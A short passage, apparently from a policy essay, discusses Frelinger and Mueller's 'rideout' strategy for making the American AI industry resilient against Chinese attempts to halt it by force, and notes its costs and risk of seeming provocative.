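Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy does not require this kind of trust. It would leave American leaders with less to fear from coming second, and a more resilient AI industry would give China less hope of stopping American progress by force. But these preparations take time, and American engineers would have to design some of them against weapons that don't exist yet. Some countermeasures might also look to China like preparations for an attack.
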